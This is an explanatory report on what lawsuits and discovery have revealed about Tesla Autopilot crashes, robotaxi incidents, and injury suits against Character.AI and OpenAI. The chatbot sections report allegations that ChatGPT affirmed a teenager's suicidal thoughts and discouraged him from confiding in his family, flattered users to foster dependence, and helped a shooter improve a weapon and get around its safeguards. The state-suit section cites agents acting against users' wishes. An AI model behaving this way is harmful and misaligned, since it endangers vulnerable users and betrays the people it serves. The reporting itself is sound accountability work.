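Older records showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for not paying attention in the three months he had owned the car. He had found that he could often restore it by pulling over, shifting into park and then into drive. On the final trip, it had already locked him out once and was one warning chime away from doing so again. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, testified that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", yet Autopilot kept working. Tesla instructed owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways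 and other roads with limited access, but the software allowed it on Card Sound Road.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee could have stopped if he had been looking, as McGee had admitted. To the plaintiffs, the video showed that the car could detect an obstacle but did nothing to warn its driver.

The experts' opinions were weaker than the snapshot data, which showed in detail what the car did but not what McGee would have done in a different car. Moore and Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, watched drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Cummings admitted that she could not know whether McGee would have picked up his phone in a car without Autopilot. Limiting where Autopilot worked would also not have stopped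 him from accelerating.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in July 2025. The plaintiffs relied heavily on the story of the missing file and called three witnesses who testified about nothing else. They argued that a company that hides data deserves punishment. Smith told jurors, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." He told the Post that Tesla had been "clumsy". An Autopilot software engineer and manager had testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted.

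According to Tesla, Judge Bloom ruled after the jury had heard this evidence that it was not relevant to punitive damages, because the company's conduct after the crash could not have caused the crash. She still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about defects in the car. She also refused Tesla's request for a mistrial or a jury instruction to correct any false impression.

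On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total was about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the missing file contributed. Cummings told a reporter that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, and Tesla quoted the remark in its motion. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars and had no part in the case, offered a different explanation in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), pointing to Tesla's marketing and to victims who had never agreed to take part in anything. Most earlier suits over deaths had involved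 people in the Tesla, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that in 2019 no car on sale had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and that the trial had become about lost data and its chief executive, Elon Musk. It also relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a family seek punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Judge Bloom had written before trial that the Key Largo case was different because its plaintiffs, unlike the Banner family, had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla replied that most of this evidence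 had turned out to be inadmissible for that purpose.

In February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), she rejected Tesla's motion and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. Business groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will make companies abandon safety features for fear of suits over misuse. It also argues that the features had drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when there is no hazard and cause a crash behind it.

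The punitive award may be reduced even if Tesla loses on everything else. Florida caps such awards at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap is three times its own share of those damages, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits the award to the amount of that share. The court could cut the award sharply and still uphold the finding that Tesla was partly at fault. The crash data are public whatever the court decides.

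### An engineer's testimony about a video

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, steered into a concrete barrier beside a highway in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but can't order changes, concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The agency did not need his family's lawsuit to establish how the crash happened.

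The lawsuit did reveal how Tesla made a marketing video that it posted in October 2016, which showed a Tesla driving through city streets and parking itself. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In a 2022 deposition taken by the family's lawyers, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film it parking itself. He said the team had meant to show what Tesla could eventually build, not what customers could buy in 2016.

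The New York Times had reported much of this in 2021 from former employees. The deposition added a named executive testifying under oath, whom Tesla could not easily dismiss as disgruntled. Reuters published his account in January 2023, and other plaintiffs used it. The court in the Key Largo case listed among the undisputed facts that Tesla had staged parts of the video and that a car had crashed during filming. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, so it was better evidence of Tesla's conduct than of what caused the Key Largo crash.

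The Huang case also produced an early dispute over whether recordings were real. The family asked Tesla to confirm that Musk had made certain recorded statements about Autopilot. Tesla's lawyers refused, arguing that public figures like him are often targets of "deepfakes", realistic fake recordings made with AI. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours.

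Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial, and asked the court to keep the amount secret. Elluswamy's testimony was already public because a party had filed the transcript in court. If the case had settled two years earlier, the public would probably never have read his testimony.

### The juries that sided with Tesla

Tesla won the first two Autopilot cases that went to trial. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had hit the center median of a city street. A juror later told Reuters that Tesla had never claimed the car was self-driving.

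The other trial concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a freeway east of Los Angeles in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers sued for $400 million. In *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*, Nayak (2023) reports for Bloomberg that the passengers' lawyer, Jonathan Michaels, used an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017, obtained in discovery. He said it identified a fault that could make the car turn the wheel too far and swerve out of its lane. Tesla answered that the analysis listed things that could go wrong in theory, so that engineers could prevent them, and did not describe a defect in the cars it sold. It also showed jurors a passenger's testimony that Lee had been drinking, and argued that there was no proof Autopilot had been on. The jury deliberated for four days before finding for Tesla.

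Lee's case is the clearest example of how little an internal document may prove. Engineers write hazard analyses to imagine failures, so an analysis that describes a swerve doesn't show why Lee's car swerved. The plaintiffs had nothing like the Key Largo snapshot to connect the analysis to the crash. Lawyers who present every such analysis as an admission of fault may also give engineers a reason to write fewer.

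In both cases Tesla won, the jurors had to decide whether Autopilot had caused one particular crash, so the verdicts don't show that the system had no flaws or that discovery found nothing. Suits that settle leave even less of a record. By August 2025 Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot cases before trial, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. The next case due for trial was over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado, who was killed when a Model 3 hit his father's pickup truck. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who had also won the Miami case, planned to ask the jury for more than a billion dollars. Tesla settled the following month.

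### Two crashes that investigators explained

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator at the wheel was watching a television show on her phone. Less than two weeks later, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so the case produced no discovery.

The public still learned more about that crash than about almost any other involving automated driving, because the NTSB investigated. Uber took part and supplied data and staff, as companies usually do in the board's investigations. The board published a preliminary report after two months and a large file of evidence in November 2019. The file shows that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicycle. Each time the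 classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

In Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the self-driving software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators. The board's file made public the kind of internal engineering decisions that plaintiffs spend years trying to get.

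The board investigates only a few road crashes each year, and it published no report on Key Largo. It also depends on cooperation. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the Huang investigation for releasing information without its approval, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil trials, which limits how much its work can help an injured family in court.

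Concealment was the main issue after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters about the first part of the crash but not the dragging. It showed the video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, but poor internet connections interrupted some of its meetings with officials, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the regulators. The department later learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

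Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm examined more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and did not conclude that the company had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors.

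The investigators had access to the emails and messages that a plaintiff would have demanded, and they finished in about three months. Cruise agreed to the investigation because it could not operate in California without its permits. Cruise also chose the investigators and decided to publish the result, so the public had to trust a law firm that worked for the company. The pedestrian settled her claim, and no court tested the firm's conclusions.

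### The crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its false report under an order that NHTSA, the car safety regulator, issued in June 2021, two years after the Key Largo crash. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which a self-driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Before the order, the agency often learned of such crashes from newspapers. In 2025, NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report some less serious crashes that involved only driver assistance.

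Companies can ask the agency to withhold parts of these reports as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was on the kind of road the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla has usually asked to withhold all three. It also withheld the descriptions of early crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in 2025, whereas Waymo has generally published such descriptions. Readers of the public data can therefore count Tesla's crashes but often can't tell what happened in them.

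The reports also depend on each company's honesty and diligence. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the agency began to examine why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. It had given a similar explanation for the missing snapshot, saying that its search had failed. NHTSA can demand corrections only after someone notices that a report is incomplete.

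### When nobody is driving

Tesla's main defense, blaming the driver, would not work for a car without one. The law firm Hanson Bridgett points out in *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* that a jury could not assign two-thirds of the blame for a driverless truck's crash to a human at the wheel. A company could still blame other road users or an unforeseeable event, and the sensor records would become the best evidence for both sides.

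Lawsuits over driverless cars have revealed far less than the Autopilot cases. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger opened the door of a stopped taxi into her path. She said the car's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. To test that claim, her lawyers would need the car's recordings of the incident and Waymo's records of earlier failures. A passenger might find it harder to obtain such evidence, since Waymo's terms of service send most disputes to arbitration. A cyclist or pedestrian who never signed up can sue in court, as Angulo and the Benavides family did.

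### What discovery added

Regulators found problems with Autopilot without relying on lawsuits. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla did not reply. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. The update did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

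Discovery also produced evidence of what Tesla knew. A survey it commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Tesla had recorded that the system repeatedly locked McGee out, but had not changed how he could use it. In written answers, it admitted knowing of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had been using automatic steering. The judge let jurors hear about these crashes even though the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar, and told jurors not to infer a defect from them. These facts matter for punitive damages, but none proves that Autopilot caused the Key Largo crash. Judge Bloom criticized the plaintiffs for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

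Discovery also let the plaintiffs check Tesla's account. The police had the Autopilot computer for five years and never got the snapshot, partly because they relied on Tesla to read it. The plaintiffs had the legal right to inspect the computer, the money to hire experts, and a reason to doubt Tesla's answer. Neither the crash-reporting order nor a company's own investigation gives an outsider all three.

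Nobody outside Tesla saw the file until five and a half years after the crash, compared with about 20 months for the NTSB's full file on Tempe. The result also depended on the plaintiffs' persistence and on luck, since the Highway Patrol had kept the computers and nothing had overwritten the file. Angulo and Neima Benavides said they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know what had happened, a choice few injured people can afford.

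Koopman advises anyone in a serious Tesla crash to keep people from touching the car's computer, because it holds a backup of the crash data if the company can't find its own copy. This advice may already be going out of date. The hacker who recovered the snapshot says Tesla has since tightened its control over crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. If he is right, families in future cases would have to rely on Tesla to search its own servers.

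## What have injury lawsuits against chatbot makers brought out so far?

After a death involving a chatbot, the family often already has the conversations on the dead person's phone, and their lawyers quote them at length in the complaint. Families of people killed in Teslas, by contrast, may need the company's help to read the car's records. Chatbot plaintiffs still need discovery to learn how the company had tested the chatbot, what its staff knew about the danger, and which safer designs they rejected.

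Discovery in these lawsuits has made almost no safety evidence public so far. Most of what outsiders know about safety testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came from employees who talked to reporters or from the company's own publications. Plaintiffs' lawyers have put this material into complaints, where readers can easily mistake it for something the lawsuit uncovered. Lawyers write a complaint before discovery starts, and it contains only claims they hope to prove.

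### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional or famous people. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built a chatbot. Her lawyers quoted messages from her son's account, but relied largely on press reports and interviews with the founders to describe the companies' motives.

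In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims against Google. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. She also held that the app could count as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for complaints about ideas that the characters expressed.

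*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides hosted by George Mason University, repeats a Politico writer's description of this ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The comparison is stronger on the law than on the evidence. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no findings about what the companies had done, whereas the tobacco suits ended with millions of internal documents in a public archive. In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, as did families in Colorado, New York and Texas. In late April the two sides were still in settlement talks, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

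No jury heard the case, and the companies' internal safety records apparently never reached the public court file. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Character Technologies tested how its characters would respond to a suicidal child, or what Google knew about the app when it licensed the company's technology in 2024. On the day Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It announced both changes without releasing the internal evidence behind them.

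### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful death suit against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, made him psychologically dependent, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

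The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before a Google event. This claim did not come from discovery. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024, citing unnamed employees, that staff felt pressed to rush the tests and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had gone through thorough mental health testing before release.

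Both accounts could be true. The hurried tests in the Post's report were part of a program for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their results might not show how a model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. To prove their claim, the Raines would need records of the tests OpenAI ran on conversations about self-harm, the dates of those tests and any advice from staff to wait. None of these records is public.

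The same allegation appears in other suits. Cedric Lacey, whose son Amaurie died, also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that represents him. As far as the public record shows, the families have not found separate evidence for this claim and are repeating what a few employees told reporters in 2024.

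The Raines' account of the self-harm rules is better supported, because OpenAI published the rules. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege, from a comparison of three documents, that the company had deliberately weakened its protections. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new rules, the model should stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. In February 2025 the company moved suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a category that called for extra care.

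Anyone can confirm from the documents that the wording changed, but not why it changed or how the change affected the model's behavior. The parents say the company wanted to keep users talking. There is also a good clinical reason not to refuse, since a suicidal person who gets a flat refusal may feel shut out and stop looking for help. Internal messages and test results from early 2025 might show which reason mattered. They would also bear on punitive damages, because the amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct rather than carelessness.

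In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot's replies had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It accused the parents of quoting his chats selectively and filed fuller transcripts under seal. The public therefore has excerpts chosen by the family and a summary written by the company, and can't check either against the whole record.

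OpenAI disclosed some important facts outside court. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. That October it estimated that 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The lawsuits and the publicity around them probably encouraged these statements, but OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, and nobody questioned its staff about the figures under oath.

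Discovery also opens the family to scrutiny. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who had attended their son's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. Their lawyers called the request harassment. A company defending a wrongful death claim can look for other causes of the death, and in a suicide case that can mean searching the family's private life. This may deter some parents from suing.

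### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked the California courts to put their suits and the Raines' before one judge through a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, the state's version of the federal multidistrict procedure. Some of these cases concern suicides, and others concern delusions or other mental harm in people who survived. In their supporting memorandum, the lawyers predicted discovery involving terabytes of data and depositions of many company witnesses.

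OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an elderly woman killed by her son. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination for 12 cases and stayed all of them until a coordination judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). During the stay, the lawyers had to keep discussing any unfinished discovery, but nobody could file a motion to force the other side to hand over records. The Raines therefore could not compel OpenAI to produce documents, at least until the stay ended.

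Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. On August 4, 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he had appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. The litigation by then also named Microsoft. He warned the lawyers to avoid unnecessary delay. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). News coverage up to then had mentioned neither a trial date nor an order requiring OpenAI to hand over its safety records.

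One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), his father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" in three sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers and did not end the conversation when their son asked about suicide. Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and the family waited three months for information. Suing in San Francisco lets them use American discovery.

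A family without the phone or the password has much less evidence. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. He had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations online. Her estate alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions about her, and that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. The estate must get the rest through its lawsuit. Soelberg's own estate has a separate suit in federal court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let it go ahead alongside the state case. OpenAI could therefore face demands for the same conversations in two courts with different rules.

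The most contested legal question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A typical complaint, such as Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes claims of both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was defective, even if its maker was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that rule. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, which gives the argument some support. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the negligence claims could survive, and the company's tests and warnings would still be relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

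Lawyers on both sides expect a fight over these records. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for safety evaluations and red-teaming results. The plaintiffs will probably need them because, as eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) explains, AI developers argue that it is hard to trace a particular reply to a particular design choice when a language model's output depends on probability and on billions of learned values. The closest equivalent to the cheaper, safer switch in the invented heater case would be a test in which the company tried two versions of the model on conversations about suicide and one did better.

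### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for what one of the lawsuits describes as "gun violence activity and planning", and the company banned it without telling the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the ban and the second account, which it says it discovered only after the shooting. In April Altman apologized to the town in a letter for not alerting the police.

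The Wall Street Journal reported the internal dispute within two weeks of the shooting, before anyone had sued OpenAI over it. According to the newspaper, employees who had seen the flagged conversations debated what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the police but had decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

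Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on April 29. They allege that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, that the managers only closed the account, and that GPT-4o was defective because it elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), published by NPR, reports that 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation. The province is now suing too.

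The September plaintiffs added a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. They say Lehane or someone working under him made the decision and Altman approved it. One plaintiff, a seventh-grade teacher, made this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet vouch for. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, and denied that political or public relations considerations played any part.

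Discovery is well suited to settle this dispute. The company's messages from June 2025 would probably show who read the conversations, what they recommended and who replied, and the plaintiffs could question those people under oath. None of those messages has become public, so the claim about Lehane remains an allegation that the company denies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the company's behavior showed incompetence and greed. But he left before Van Rootselaar's account was flagged, so he can't say who made this decision.

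Even complete records would not settle what caused the attack. The plaintiffs must show that a call to the police, or a different model, would probably have prevented it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that it is often unclear what leads a person to commit an atrocity. He also thinks chatbot cases are really about regulating speech rather than defective products.

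### The order to unseal the shooter's chats

The survivors and the victims' families had no access to Van Rootselaar's account, so the chat logs in the court file presumably came from OpenAI. Some of their content is public through leaks. Mother Jones, an American magazine, published articles describing her conversations in September and November, and the Canadian news site The Tyee carried the November one as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). The Canadian Press notes that Follman quoted several unnamed sources. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised a firearm accessory she had made, later advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards.

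OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. She applied the "compelling reasons" test, which governs most sealing in the western states, and found that the defendants had not given specific reasons strong enough to outweigh the public's interest. She called their request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already described many of the conversations, which had leaked. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling.

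OpenAI also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. She dismissed the company's reference to the privacy law as vague. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in British Columbia had come forward to claim a privacy interest.

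OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids providers of email and similar services to disclose the contents of their users' messages. Courts have held that the Act contains no exception for demands in civil suits, so a plaintiff usually can't make an email company hand over a stranger's messages. If the Act covered ChatGPT, people injured by a user might be unable to get that user's conversations from OpenAI. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that it does. Another court could decide differently on a fuller argument, but for now OpenAI has lost a defense that might have kept such logs from both plaintiffs and the public.

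Corley did allow narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, of conversations with tactical advice or practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to propose a limited way of sealing that material. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, which the plaintiffs also wanted removed. Van Rootselaar had presented herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems. Corley wrote that ChatGPT's responses to her, allegedly including responses to requests for violent sexual fantasies, were a central issue in the cases.

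Corley set the release for December 8, so the logs were not public as of December 5. Once they are released, readers will be able to check the magazine's account against the text and see how ChatGPT responded over time. They won't see the conversations about weapons, which would be the most useful for judging how much practical help ChatGPT gave a person planning an attack. Withholding those is reasonable, since publishing them could help the next attacker. The logs also won't show what OpenAI's employees thought when they read some of the same conversations in June 2025.

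Judges have ordered much larger disclosures of chats outside the injury cases. In a copyright suit, OpenAI had to give its opponents 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, but the conversations remain under a protective order.

### The state suits

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, two months after a group of states settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week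 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI promised safety that it did not deliver. They cite suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They also complain of sycophancy, some models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which they say the company exploited to make people dependent. OpenAI publicly withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and explained afterward that it had not been testing for sycophancy before release. The states can therefore prove part of this charge from the company's own statements, but they would need internal evidence to prove that it deliberately exploited the problem.

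Much of the rest also comes from published material. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking a public 2023 pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company had not kept the pledge. The states rely on whistleblowers for the claim that OpenAI released new models without enough testing. They also cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as evidence that AI agents may act against their users' wishes. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents, which could bring records of those tests into discovery.

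Under most state consumer protection laws, an attorney general who suspects a violation can use a subpoena or civil investigative demand to make a company produce documents, answer written questions or send employees to testify before any suit is filed. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character Technologies over chatbots that users might take for mental health professionals.

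Florida law gives the state's attorney general this power, and he states in the complaint that his office investigated the matters alleged. That statement does not show whether OpenAI handed over internal records or what they contained. The office pleaded matters outside its own knowledge on information and belief, as private plaintiffs do. Material that a state collects this way is usually confidential during the investigation, and the public sees it only if the state quotes it in a filing or releases it later.

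Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims at the same time. OpenAI could have to produce overlapping records under nine protective orders, and a document sealed in one state might become public in another. The states could also agree to share what they find. Florida is also criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Prosecutors can compel evidence too, but they normally keep it confidential unless they bring charges.

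## What have copyright, contract and trade-secret suits shown about discovery inside AI companies?

Newspapers, authors and one of OpenAI's founders have obtained far more of the company's internal records than any family suing over harm. They sued over copyright and broken promises, and they could afford to argue over records for years. Most of what they obtained has little to do with safety, but their cases show what judges will order an AI company to hand over, and on what terms.

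### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Because he claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI for the good of humanity, his lawyers could question witnesses about how its leaders ran it, including the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. The board's only public explanation had been that he was "not consistently candid" with it.

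In October 2025 Musk's lawyers deposed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but a copy survived and became an exhibit. He said most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

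OpenAI says Altman's firing was not about safety. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, that worries about product safety had not driven their decision, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

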